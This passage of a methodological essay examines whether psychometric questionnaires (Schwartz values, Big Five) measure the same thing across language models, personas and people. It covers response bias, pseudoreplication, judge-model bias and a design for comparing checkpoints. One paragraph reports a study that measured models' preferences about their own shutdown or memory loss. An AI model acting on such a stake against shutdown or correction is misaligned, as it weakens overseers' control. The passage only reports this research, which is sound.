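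Averaging does little to remove a model's tendency to choose high numbers, just as it does little to remove a bias shared by a whole country. Sočan also shows, in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, that two individuals from different groups with the same score can have different expected latent values even when scalar invariance holds. Suppose a scale has a reliability of 0.8, and base models average 4 on it while instruction-tuned models average 5. If one model of each kind scores 4.8, the best estimates of their latent values are 0.8 × 4.8 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.64 and 0.8 × 4.8 + 0.2 × 5 = 4.84. The difference shrinks as the scale becomes more reliable.

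Outside evidence is easier to collect for models than for countries. Nobody can rerun a country's history, but a researcher can put a model in thousands of situations in which it has to advise a user or choose between two people's interests. Researchers can then apply Welzel's criterion directly by testing whether models with the same questionnaire score behave the same way. If a new checkpoint's benevolence score rises from 4.2 to 5.0 and its behaviour changes as much as behaviour differs between other models with those scores, the rise probably reflects more than a new way of answering. If its behaviour stays the same, the rise is harder to interpret. The model may be using the scale differently, or its values may have changed without affecting those particular choices. Such gaps between questionnaire answers and behaviour do occur in language models.

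The objections by Meuleman and by Fischer still apply to such a test. Training a model to sound caring can raise both its questionnaire score and its score on written dilemmas, so the two may agree because they share a bias. Researchers should therefore include behaviour that doesn't depend on how the model describes itself, and check that the scoring of that behaviour is also comparable. They also need enough models. With ten, a correlation has to exceed 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and ten models from the same developer or with similar training data provide less evidence than ten independent ones.

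## How can an invariance test be run on language models at all?

An invariance test compares groups of respondents. Researchers estimate the factor model's loadings from how answers to different items vary together within a group, and a common guideline is to have about 300 people. But a language model is a single system. At temperature zero it fills in a questionnaire almost identically each time, so the researcher has one row of data and no covariances.

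Researchers therefore have to create the variation themselves, and what the test means depends on how they do it. They can sample answers to the same prompt many times, reword the prompt, ask the model to play different people, or question many models.

| Respondents | Why their answers differ | What a comparison can show |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated samples | Chance in the choice of each answer | Whether expected answers to one prompt differ |
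| Paraphrased prompts | Sensitivity to wording and format | Whether a result holds under other reasonable prompts |
| Assigned personas | How the model portrays different people | Whether items work alike for simulated populations |
| Many models | Differences in design and training | Whether items work alike for two kinds of model |

### Repeated samples

Suppose a researcher collects 300 answers from one model to each of three benevolence items, asking each item in a fresh conversation every time. The seventh answer to one item then has no connection with the seventh answer to another. The expected covariance between the items is zero, so there is no factor to find, however benevolent the model is.

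If the model answers the whole questionnaire in one session, as in the study by Rozen and colleagues, its answers can correlate because it generates each one from text that includes the earlier ones. For example, a run that happens to begin with a 6 may continue with more 6s. Lin (2026) warns in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* that very high consistency between items can arise this way.

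Under neither procedure are 300 runs equivalent to 300 respondents, because the runs all come from the same trained network and differ only by chance, whereas people differ in upbringing and experience. According to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), fresh completions may be independent draws from one model's output distribution. But treating them as independent participants inflates the effective sample size and makes confidence intervals too narrow, a mistake known as pseudoreplication.

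Didenko and colleagues cite a formula from survey sampling that shows how much treating repeated runs as independent can overstate the sample size. If N answers come in clusters of n, and answers in the same cluster correlate at ρ, they are worth about N / [1 + ρ(n − 1)] independent answers. With 25 models, 30 runs each and a ρ of 0.9, the 750 answers are worth about 28 independent answers.

Because runs are cheap, a researcher can also easily collect enough of them for the chi-square test to reject almost any constraint.

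Repeated samples still help estimate a model's expected answer to a particular prompt. If the answers have a standard deviation of 0.5, 100 runs give a standard error of 0.05. But *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using models as raters, points out that consistency between runs generalises only to that prompt and model. Extra runs also add little after a point. In one analysis that Didenko and colleagues cite, going from 1 run to 20 raised the generalizability coefficient from 0.347 to 0.365. This coefficient is the share of the differences between scores that would recur under other, equally acceptable conditions.

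### Paraphrased prompts

A researcher can also treat each version of a prompt as a respondent. The answers then vary because the model is sensitive to features of the prompt that shouldn't matter. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (*The Unsampled Truth*, 2026) measured this sensitivity with two personality questionnaires, one on the Big Five traits and one on the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. They tested 13 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For each of five personas, they wrote five equivalent versions each of the persona description, the instructions, the item and the answer symbols. Combining these gave 625 prompts per persona and item.

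On the Big Five questionnaire, switching between two equivalent prompts shifted a model's answers by about 0.5 to 1.05 points on average, on a five-point scale. The instructions and the answer symbols, such as letters in place of numbers, usually had more effect than the wording of the item. For many items, these supposedly irrelevant features together explained more of the variation than the persona did. Larger models did better, but the problem remained for some items even at 14 billion parameters. The researchers did not test the much larger commercial models.

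Variation caused by prompt format is a poor basis for a factor analysis of values. If labelling the answer options with letters instead of numbers raises every answer by half a point, all the items will correlate across prompts, and the analysis will find a strong general factor. That factor reflects a response bias and would appear even if the items had nothing else in common.

Paraphrases are better suited to checking whether a difference between two checkpoints holds when the wording changes. The researcher has to decide which wordings are equivalent, which is partly a decision about the construct. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* gives the example of a paraphrase that adds a criterion and so becomes a different instrument.

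Changing the format of the question can matter even more. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) studied models' preferences about their own treatment, such as being shut down or losing their memory between conversations, rather than Schwartz's values. It tested eight models on 15 such outcomes in five formats, including forced choices and exchange rates between outcomes. Three models gave too few usable answers to be included in the main analysis. Only 12.4% of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's was consistent across formats. The other 87.6% depended on the combination of model, format and outcome.

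With all five formats, the generalizability coefficient was 0.348. The error variance is inversely proportional to the number of formats, so raising the coefficient to 0.80 would take about 38 formats, or 7.5 times as many. A researcher who compares two checkpoints with a single questionnaire should therefore be cautious about attributing the result to the models themselves.

### Assigned personas

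Asking a model to play many different people produces data that look like an ordinary survey. Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o-mini in *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*. In one of their four studies, they simulated 331 people who matched real British respondents in age and gender, gave them a questionnaire on how competent they felt with information and communication technology, and averaged the answers over three versions of the prompt. They then tested invariance between the 153 simulated men and 178 simulated women, and separately between the real and simulated respondents.

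| Level | CFI, simulated men and women | CFI, real and simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | 0.954 | 0.953 |
| Metric | 0.953 | 0.937 |
| Scalar | 0.932 | 0.906 |

Between simulated men and women, CFI fell by 0.021 at the scalar step, about twice the researchers' limit of 0.010. By that criterion, the questionnaire reached only metric invariance, so the average scores of the simulated men and women are not comparable. The researchers still counted their hypothesis of invariance across gender as supported. In the comparison with real people, CFI had already fallen by more than the limit at the metric step.

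Results for the other questionnaires varied. For the one on awareness of climate change, the scalar model for simulated men and women had a CFI of only 0.640. Two new questionnaires, on shame about using AI and on anxiety about AI, passed easily, as their CFI fell by 0.003 or less at the scalar step. The researchers had selected the items for both using simulated answers from the same model, which may have helped them pass.

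The scalar failure in the technology study is a finding about how GPT-4o-mini portrays men and women, not about how confident the model itself is with technology, if that question makes sense. On some items, the gap between simulated men's and women's answers was larger or smaller than their difference in overall confidence would predict. The prompts specified only age and gender, so two simulated women of the same age differed only by chance. Cipriani and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that treating such random variation as individual differences is a category error.

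Simulated respondents can also make a questionnaire look better than it is. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) examined 37 models that answered workplace questionnaires as simulated respondents. On average, 67% of subscale pairs correlated too strongly to count as separate constructs. For work engagement, an index of how well the factors matched averaged 0.859, which looks good, but random matching produced 0.764, and ten of the models did no better than chance.

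### Do persona data reveal anything about the model?

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, object that studies of this kind concern simulated people, not a model's intrinsic personality. They also consider it "trivial and irrelevant" to treat factor fit or invariance as a sign of a model's capability, since even human populations often fail such tests. They prefer measures that can show gradual improvement, such as whether simulated personality changes with age as human personality does.

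The objection about intrinsic traits is correct. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the assigned persona explained 92.3% of the variance in self-reported scores and the choice of model 0.3%. A factor analysis of such data would mostly describe the personas.

The models played the personas differently, even though the choice of model explained only 0.3% of the variance. On the study's 36-point scale, personas of moderate intensity averaged 15.7 when Claude played them and 22.1 when GPT-OSS did. The model's share is small because the personas ranged from low to high intensity, which produced much larger differences.

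Bai and colleagues' point about human populations is a less convincing reason to skip the test. If two groups fail it, whether human or simulated, researchers can't safely compare their averages. Sühr and colleagues argue that nobody can prove a model lacks a personality, but researchers can investigate whether the theory behind a questionnaire explains a model's answers as well as it explains people's.

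Persona data can also provide evidence about individual items. Suppose two checkpoints answer for the same 300 personas, and the later checkpoint gives higher ratings on one benevolence item but not on the others. That item probably works differently in the two checkpoints. The researcher would still have to check whether the same shift occurs when the model answers without a persona.

### Many models

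With a sample of models, the latent variable describes how models differ. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, built a questionnaire to measure such differences. It covers behavioural tendencies, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, rather than values. Twenty-five models from 17 developers rated 240 statements about themselves, 30 times each, always in a fresh conversation. Contreras split the runs into two halves of 15 and gave each run a weight of 1/15, so every model counted once.

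The first half of the runs yielded five factors, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. He kept the 100 items that loaded clearly on one of them. The factors reappeared in the second half, with a similarity between loadings of at least 0.957, where 1 is a perfect match. But a strict confirmatory model had a comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.528, far below the usual minimum of 0.90. A looser model that let items load on several factors reached 0.646.

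The replication is weaker evidence than it seems, because both halves came from the same 25 models. Averages over 15 runs barely change between halves, so the second half largely repeats the first. Contreras also ran a more demanding check, leaving out one developer at a time. Most factors remained similar, but without OpenAI's four models the similarity for verbosity fell to 0.611.

The low CFI is also hard to interpret. The average answers of 25 models can vary in at most 24 independent directions, which is too few to determine the covariances among 100 items. The five factors may describe these models reasonably well, but the data can't support an invariance test between, say, open and closed models, because the configural model already fits badly and each group would have only about a dozen members.

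A study that uses models as respondents needs a large and varied sample. Didenko and colleagues cite a standard minimum of about 50 clusters for common statistical corrections, and note that with 11 to 20 models, a test designed for a 5% false-positive rate may have a rate of 8% to 12%. Lin recommends treating results from fewer than five models as descriptive. Models from the same developer often share training data, which makes the effective sample smaller than the number of models.

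If a test compared two checkpoints, each group would contain only one model. A sample of models is more useful for testing a general claim, such as that instruction tuning raises benevolence scores. For that claim, a researcher could compare 50 or more base models with their instruction-tuned versions.

### When another model scores the answers

Researchers who use open questions often have a second model score the replies, as Bhatia and colleagues did with GPT-4o. This judge model is part of the instrument, so if it scores two checkpoints' replies by different standards, the comparison isn't invariant, even if the checkpoints are equally benevolent.

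The choice of judge can change the results considerably. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models score 1,946 company earnings calls on 13 measures, such as sentiment and integrity, using identical instructions. The models' rankings of the calls correlated at only 0.52 on average, ranging from 0.85 for sentiment to 0.23 for a measure that just required counting specific words. About a third of the variance came from differences between the calls, a third from some models giving generally higher scores than others, and a third from differences in how models scored particular calls. Averaging the seven models' scores made the rankings reliable for ten measures, but made the score levels reliable for only five.

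Using the same judge for both checkpoints removes its general leniency from the comparison, but not its reaction to a particular style. If a judge gives higher benevolence scores to longer replies, a checkpoint that writes more will seem more benevolent. Contreras found evidence of this kind of bias when three judge models and 151 people rated how the 25 models behaved. The judge models' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

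On responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judge models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. With 25 models, the gap was only just significant (p = 0.04), but it is still a reason not to validate a questionnaire with a judge model alone.

Ordinary reliability statistics can't reveal such problems. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-point checklists. A common reliability coefficient was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so it gave no sign of the judge's errors. In simulations, the coefficient for a judge with the same error rate ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers varied in quality. Comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct ones did reveal its bias, since it accepted 10.4% of missing points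 and rejected only 0.1% of those present. A researcher comparing checkpoints could calculate both error rates for each one.

Rasch analysis offers a more detailed test. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied it to nine models that rated social media comments for hate speech. Their model gives the odds that a rater chooses answer k over the next lower answer:

log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

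Here θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is the difficulty of the question, α is the severity of the rater, and τₖ is the threshold for that answer. A rater with a high α needs a more hateful comment before giving a high answer.

When Sachdeva and Boudol built the scale from the models' ratings alone, it ranked comments much as the human scale did, with a correlation of 0.916. But the models gave high ratings on dehumanization, violence or genocide only to far more extreme comments. The thresholds for these three questions were also out of order, so a higher answer did not consistently indicate a more hateful comment. The models still agreed well with each other, with an agreement coefficient of 0.758 on the violence question, which shows that judges can agree even when a rating scale doesn't work properly.

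The researchers also fixed the comments and questions at their human-calibrated values and estimated only how the models used the scale. A researcher studying values could likewise fix replies at the benevolence ratings people have already given them, and add a term that lets the judge's severity differ between checkpoints. If that term is clearly different from zero, the judge is rating some checkpoints more harshly than others.

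### A design for comparing two checkpoints

A developer who wants to know whether fine-tuning made a model more benevolent has no published standard to follow, but the methods above suggest the following procedure.

1. State the claim. "The new checkpoint is more benevolent" is a claim about the latent mean and requires scalar invariance. "The new checkpoint gives higher ratings on this questionnaire" requires only enough runs under a reasonable range of prompts. A claim about fine-tuning in general requires many pairs of checkpoints.

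2. Choose the respondents. For one pair, a practical choice is several hundred detailed personas, which both checkpoints play. The descriptions should not mention how much each person values helping others, because the items would then measure how well the model follows instructions. The researcher can average several runs per persona, but the persona remains the unit of analysis. Since both checkpoints play the same personas, the factor model should let each item's residuals correlate between checkpoints. Both checkpoints also need to answer without a persona, because only those answers bear on the model's own benevolence.

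3. Balance the keying and the option order. Half the items should be reverse-keyed, and each item should appear with the answer scale in both directions. Didenko and colleagues cite a test of GPT-4 in which spending the same budget on different option orders instead of more repeats raised agreement from 60.9% to 62.5%. The balance needs another check after any items are dropped, since Contreras's boldness and verbosity factors ended up with few reversed items.

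4. Add fixed anchor cases. Both checkpoints rate the same fictional characters, as in the anchoring vignettes used with people. If the model's own benevolence score rises by 0.8 and its ratings of the characters rise by 0.7, most of the increase probably comes from a change in how it uses the scale. When a judge model scores free text, it should also score a fixed set of replies that people have already rated.

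5. Simulate the power needed. The researcher generates artificial data with the planned number of personas and runs, adds the smallest item shift that would matter, and counts how often the test detects it. As a rough guide, take three items with equal loadings and residual variances of 1, in two independent groups. Detecting a shift of 0.3 in one intercept 80% of the time takes about 320 respondents per group, and a shift of 0.12 takes about 2,000. The simulation should also include data with no shift, to show how often the test raises a false alarm.

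6. Test the levels in order. The researcher tests the configural, metric and scalar models in turn and reports the size of any violation as well as whether each level passed. If each persona gives a single answer per item, the thresholds should be equal too, which Lin describes as the usual standard for language models. Any item that gets the same answer from every persona needs replacing.

7. Locate the failing items. The researcher frees the loadings or intercepts that differ and checks how much the estimated change in benevolence depends on them. The statistics can't settle which items are biased, but the anchor cases and the wording may help. Collecting new data is much cheaper than in a survey of people, so the researcher can rewrite a failing item and test it on new personas. If most items fail, the results support only statements about individual items.

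8. Check against behaviour. Both checkpoints advise users or choose between people's interests, and human raters score a sample of the replies without knowing which checkpoint wrote them. This step matters because a questionnaire can look sound and still fail to predict behaviour. Contreras's five factors were highly reliable, yet the models' self-descriptions correlated with human ratings of their behaviour at only 0.09 on average. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), personas changed the personality traits that models reported but had no consistent effect on sycophancy or risk-taking.

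## Do questionnaires measure the same thing in people and in different models?

Most direct evidence comes from personality questionnaires, because researchers gave them to language models early and often. Many of these studies assumed that a test that works for people also works for models. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) checked this assumption on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, using two questionnaires on the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism).

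The first questionnaire has 50 items, and more than a million people had answered it online. To measure "agree bias", the researchers flipped the answers to the reverse-keyed items and subtracted the average of these flipped answers from the average of the ordinary ones. A consistent respondent scores about 0, and one who strongly agrees with everything scores 4. People averaged close to 0, while GPT-4 scored 0.6 and the other two models about 1.5. GPT-4's bias exceeded that of 89% of people, which is high but not statistically significant.

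For the second test, each model answered a 60-item questionnaire as 100 different personas. People's answers to these items form five groups, one for each trait, but no model's answers grouped this way.

| Respondents | Cronbach's alpha | CFI, one trait at a time | CFI, all five traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
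| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

Cronbach's alpha is a common measure of reliability that rises when the items correlate more strongly. By alpha alone, the answers from GPT-4 and Llama 2 were about as reliable as people's. But the factor models fitted so badly that the questionnaire failed at the configural level, so Sühr and colleagues could not compare loadings or intercepts.

The human figures in the table are also below the usual minimum of 0.90, so poor fit to these simple statistical models is not unique to language models. The human figure for all five traits comes from the shorter questionnaire. People and language models differed more clearly when the researchers split each trait into three narrower ones and added a factor for acquiescence. That statistical model fitted the human data acceptably or nearly so, but the software could not find a solution for any of the language models.

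The later position paper by Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) illustrates the problem with one item about being inventive. The item's standardized loading on openness was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 in 100 runs of GPT-4, so openness explained 36% of the variance in people's answers and 6% in the model's.

This example is weaker evidence than it looks, because a standardized loading also depends on how much the respondents differ. Suppose the item works identically in both groups, with an unstandardized loading of 0.6 and a residual variance of 0.64. The standardized loading is then 0.60 if the latent variance is 1, but about 0.25 if the latent variance is 0.12, which is plausible for repeated runs of one model. GPT-4 also gave the same answer to 18 of the 60 items in every run, so the researchers had to drop them. The persona data are better evidence because the personas at least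 differed from each other.

### Separating a trait from a response bias

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) treated each model as one respondent, which avoids the problems of personas and repeated runs. They tested 56 instruction-tuned models, 46 open and ten proprietary, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4. The models completed 29 instruments that measure personality or willingness to take risks, not values. They answered each item in a fresh conversation at temperature zero.

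Their response equation is

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here x is the answer, m the midpoint of the scale, θ the respondent's trait and ε the noise. The key k is +1 for an ordinary (forward-keyed) item and −1 for a reversed one. The response bias b moves every answer in the same direction, whatever the item is about. Averaging over many items removes most of the noise, which leaves

forward mean = θ + b

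reverse mean = 2m − θ + b

The trait raises the forward mean and lowers the reverse mean, while the bias raises both. The trait estimate is therefore m plus half the difference between the two means, and the bias estimate is half their sum, minus m. If a respondent averages 4.5 on forward items and 2.5 on reversed items of a five-point scale (m = 3), the trait estimate is 3 + (4.5 − 2.5) / 2 = 4, and the bias estimate is (4.5 + 2.5) / 2 − 3 = 0.5. The agree bias in the 2023 study is twice this bias estimate, so an agree bias of 1.5 corresponds to a b of 0.75.

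If the trait θ and the bias b are independent across respondents, the covariance between the forward and reverse means is the variance of b minus the variance of θ. The correlation between the two means is therefore negative when respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive when they differ mainly in bias. Meyer and colleagues calculated this correlation for the 56 models and for 20,993 people on a 300-item Big Five questionnaire.

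| Trait | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

Bias accounts for a share (1 + r) / 2 of the differences, where r is the correlation in the table. This share is 81% to 90% for models and 9% to 16% for people.

Leaving out the five models that gave the same number for every item only lowered the correlations to between +0.55 and +0.74, so those models do not explain the result. Many reversed items contain a "not", and models handle negation unreliably, but using only reversed items without negation changed the correlations by at most 0.08.

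The three models in the 2023 study all agreed too much, but the direction of the bias varied among these 56 models, with some favouring the high end of the scale and others the low end. A general habit of pleasing the user would probably push them all the same way. Meyer and colleagues leave the cause open.

These biases violate measurement invariance between models. Two models with the same θ should give the same answers, but they don't if one has a b of 0.5 and the other a b of −0.5. People have such biases too, but a national average combines a thousand or more respondents, and their individual biases largely cancel unless most of them are biased in the same direction. A model has only one b, so its bias doesn't cancel in this way.

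For simplicity, the equation assumes that every item has the same loading and that the bias affects each item equally. Like balanced keying, it also counts a tendency to give admirable answers as part of the trait. Actual dispositions could therefore explain even less of the differences than the 10% to 19% attributed to the trait.

### Why a biased questionnaire looks reliable

Researchers often defend a questionnaire by pointing out that a model answers its items consistently. The usual evidence is Cronbach's alpha, which for k items with an average correlation of r is

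α = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Before calculating it, researchers flip the reversed answers. Under the equation above, two items with the same key then have a covariance of σ²(θ) + σ²(b), where σ² stands for variance. If all items are forward-keyed, bias adds to their correlation exactly as a trait does. Two items with opposite keys have a covariance of σ²(θ) − σ²(b). In a questionnaire with equal numbers of each, the average covariance works out as

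σ²(θ) − σ²(b) / (k − 1)

The bias has almost disappeared from this average, and what is left of it counts against reliability.

Suppose two groups take a ten-item questionnaire with a noise variance of 1 per item. Members of the first group differ mostly in bias, and members of the second differ mostly in the trait.

| Group | Variance of trait | Variance of bias | Alpha, all items forward-keyed | Alpha, half reversed |
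|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differs mostly in bias | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Differs mostly in trait | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

With forward-keyed items only, nothing distinguishes the two groups. With balanced items, the first group's reliability vanishes.

Meyer and colleagues found this pattern across their 29 instruments. When all or nearly all the items pointed the same way, the models' alphas were 0.85 to 0.96, which most psychologists would consider good or excellent. On balanced instruments, the average correlation between items was close to zero, and alpha fell as low as −0.52. The share of reversed items correlated at −0.95 with the models' average inter-item correlation, compared with −0.41 for people. For models, this correlation ranged from −0.83 to −0.95 across all ten ways of asking the questions, including with the answer scale reversed.

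The instruments included behavioural tasks, such as choosing between gambles, and these were no less prone to bias. If the risky gamble is always option B, a model that tends to pick the letter B will appear risk-seeking. The scenarios used by Didenko and colleagues have the same weakness, because the option that raised the score nearly always came second. A behavioural check on a value questionnaire is useful only if the researcher varies the position and label of the options.

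The PVQ has no reversed items, so a high alpha on its benevolence scale can't show that models differ in benevolence. Centring removes a model's bias only if that bias is the same for every portrait, and it is unknown whether this holds for values. In this study, a model's bias was most stable within one questionnaire and less stable across questionnaires and tasks. The researchers warn that their results may not extend beyond personality and risk.

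They also scored each model twice on 14 of the instruments, once using only the forward items and once using only the reversed items. The two profiles nearly matched for the average person but were far apart for many models. A researcher could make such a model look more or less neurotic by choosing which items to keep. Part of this difference arises because averaging thousands of people cancels their individual biases, which brings the average person's two profiles closer together. The correlations in the earlier table are a fairer comparison because they treat people as individuals.

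### Do models differ enough to compare?

Bias could account for most of the differences between models' scores either because it is unusually large or because the models differ little in the trait being measured. Suppose the bias has a standard deviation of 0.3 among both models and people, while the trait has a standard deviation of 0.1 among models and 0.9 among people. Bias then accounts for 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 90% of the variance between models but only 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.81) = 10% of the variance between people, although it is equally strong in both groups.

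The evidence suggests both explanations are partly right. Open models generally had larger biases than people, while the most capable models came closer to human levels. Models also clustered near the midpoint of each trait. A larger study, *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026), gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families and also found little variation. Differences between models made up only 3% of the variance in scores.

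A questionnaire written to tell people apart may therefore be poor at telling models apart. A ranking can still be the same every time, particularly at temperature zero, but it then rests on small differences that a modest bias could reverse.

One possible reason for the failure is that the items were written for humans. A statement about enjoying parties, for example, makes little sense for a language model. Zierahn and colleagues assessed five Big Five inventories and found that the original items did not describe models adequately, but that versions adapted for models could. Even with the adapted items, the five-factor structure did not appear, and four of the five traits correlated with one another at 0.92 or more. Two traits correlated at 0.92 share about 85% of their variance, so there is little reason to score a model on them separately.

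A response bias could produce such correlations if the items mostly point the same way. A tendency to give socially desirable answers could also produce them, since people generally admire those who are kind, organised and calm. Reversed items would expose the response bias but not the tendency towards socially desirable answers. Schwartz's values may have a similar problem, because a model trained to sound considerate could rate both benevolence and universalism highly without distinguishing between them.

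### Do simulated people answer like the people they imitate?

Some researchers create a "digital twin" by giving a model detailed information about a real person and asking it to answer as that person would. This allows a stricter comparison than an invented persona does, because researchers can check the model's answers against the person's own.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested personality questionnaires in this way. They used four models (DeepSeek V4-Flash, Qwen 3.5 Plus, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b) and seven levels of information about each person, from basic demographics such as age and gender to nearly all of the person's answers to other parts of the survey. One dataset covered 2,058 Americans and a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, and the other covered 702 Americans and a 60-item one.

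The researchers used a network instead of a factor model. Each item is a point in the network, and two items are linked if their answers remain correlated after accounting for all the other items. An algorithm then groups closely linked items into clusters, which should correspond to the five traits. Configural invariance means that people and their twins produce the same clusters. An item's network loading is the total strength of its links within its cluster, and metric invariance means that these loadings are equal for people and twins. To test metric invariance, the researchers shuffled the labels "person" and "twin" many times and checked whether the real difference in loadings was larger than the differences produced by shuffling.

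On the 44-item questionnaire, Gemma's twins reproduced the five clusters at every level of information. gpt-oss-120b's twins did so at four levels, DeepSeek's at three and Qwen's at one. Most of the other comparisons agreed only after the researchers removed some items. No comparison between people and twins reached metric invariance. More than half of the items had significantly different loadings, which were often stronger in the twins.

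The 60-item questionnaire gave a milder result, with fewer than half of the items loading differently in any comparison. The researchers call this partial metric invariance. However, the smaller sample made differences harder to detect, and the researchers had already removed some items. For Qwen's twins with full information, they had to remove 14 of the 60 before the clusters matched. Even the human answers did not divide neatly into the five traits, so the questionnaire is part of the problem.

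The clusters were also more similar between different models' twins when the models had richer information, and on the 60-item questionnaire the loadings differed mainly when the information was sparse. A likely reason is that a model given only someone's age and gender has to fill in the rest from its own assumptions, which vary between models. Comparing two models through thinly described personas is therefore riskier than comparing them through detailed ones.

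The network method has no scalar level, so it can't show whether the average scores of people and twins are comparable. Zhang and Ma left out the scalar test because twins' answers vary less than people's, which they argue would make the intercepts differ automatically. This argument is too strong because a factor model lets each group have its own latent variance. A narrower spread doesn't by itself violate scalar invariance, although it can if the twins avoid the ends of the scale.

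They used the real answers of 10% to 50% of the participants to estimate how far the twins' answers were off on each item, then corrected the other twins' answers. This removed most of the difference in average trait scores but hardly improved the match between individual people and their twins. The correction needs human answers as a target, so it can't be used on a model's answers about itself.

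*Plausible but Not Valid* audited 37 models on workplace questionnaires. The models answered on behalf of 100 real Lithuanian employees from a sample of 263, and how well they preserved the human factors depended heavily on the questionnaire. For work performance, the match with the human factors averaged 0.828, compared with 0.365 for randomly matched items, and all 30 models with a usable solution beat chance. For attitudes to change, the match averaged 0.770, compared with 0.730 for randomly matched items, and only 16 of the 37 models beat chance. The audit also attempted an invariance test based on CFI but left it out of the scoring because the factor models did not converge reliably.

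In the simulated answers, 67% of subscale pairs overlapped too much, compared with 33% in the real employees' answers. The simulated answers also distorted relations with other variables, which metric invariance is supposed to protect. Statistical models trained on simulated answers predicted real employees' results worse than guessing the average would have (R² = −0.14), while models trained on real answers reached an R² of 0.28.

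As a simple baseline, the researchers built a statistical generator that contained no language model and only copied the answer frequencies and correlations of the other 163 employees. On their index of similarity to the full human sample, the generator scored 0.82, the best language model 0.81, and the real answers of the same 100 employees 0.89. Unlike the language models, the generator had the advantage of using human answers to the same questions. Its score still shows that a set of answers can look psychologically coherent without coming from anything that has the trait.

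### Do models reproduce Schwartz's circle?

Rozen and colleagues studied values directly by testing whether models' PVQ ratings produce Schwartz's circle. They calculated the correlations between the 19 narrower values and used them to map the values, placing strongly correlated ones close together. They then measured how far each value lay from its position on a map of human data from 49 cultural groups. A misfit of 0 would mean that the two maps match perfectly.

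The result depended on the prompt. The basic prompt contained only the questionnaire's instructions. The others told the model to answer as someone with a certain name, as someone with a given age, gender, job and hobby, as a character the model had invented earlier, or as a person who holds a particular value, such as caring about protecting nature from pollution. The researchers call this last prompt a value anchor.

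| Prompt | Misfit with the human map, range over models and temperatures |
|---|---|
| Basic | 0.42 to 0.92 |
| Name | 0.12 to 0.71 |
| Demographic details | 0.15 to 0.75 |
| Invented character | 0.22 to 0.58 |
| Value anchor | 0.10 to 0.23 |

Every run of the basic prompt used nearly the same text, so the correlations mostly reflect chance and wouldn't be expected to form a circle. They couldn't have shown coherent priorities even if the models had them, so the poor result doesn't support Rozen and colleagues' conclusion that models can't be treated as individuals with coherent priorities.

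The good result for value anchors also has a simple explanation, which the researchers partly give. When a model played someone who holds one value, it rated that value highest, its neighbours nearly as high and the opposite values lowest. Plotted around the circle, the ratings followed a wave.

That wave is enough to produce the circle. Suppose a persona anchored at angle φ rates the value at angle x as cos(x − φ), apart from a constant. If the anchors are spread evenly, the correlation between the values at x and y is cos(x − y). With 19 equally spaced values, neighbours then correlate at about 0.95 and values on opposite sides at almost −1, so the map is a perfect circle.

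The study therefore shows that these models know which values go together and can apply that knowledge to 57 items after a hint about one value. This supports using the PVQ to compare personas, but it is much weaker evidence about a model's own values. The 300 runs contained only 19 anchors, about 16 runs for each, so they are closer to 19 respondents than to 300.

Reproducing the circle also doesn't establish that scores are comparable. Two models could produce the same circle even if one rated every benevolence portrait a point higher, so a match is evidence only of similar structure, roughly the configural level of invariance.

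The models also ranked the values much as people do, with rank correlations above 0.8 for many combinations of model and prompt. But GPT-4 with the basic prompt had a very low correlation. As with countries, bias in particular items could still distort such rankings.

### Which country's values are closest to a model's?

Researchers often place a model on a map of national cultures by comparing its average answers with each country's, then report the nearest country. The distances are meaningful only if every item works the same way in the model and in all the countries. Answers from European countries failed the scalar test even when compared only with each other, and the personality studies give little reason to expect models' answers to pass it.

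A response bias can change which country a model appears closest to. Suppose three countries have the average ratings below, and a model has the same true priorities and rating habits as country A, apart from this bias. In the first case, the bias raises all the model's answers by 0.5. In the second, it raises only the benevolence ratings, perhaps because the benevolence portraits sound like a good assistant.

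| | Benevolence | Power | Centred benevolence | Centred power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 4.8 | 3.0 | +0.9 | −0.9 |
| Country B | 5.2 | 3.6 | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Country C | 5.2 | 3.0 | +1.1 | −1.1 |
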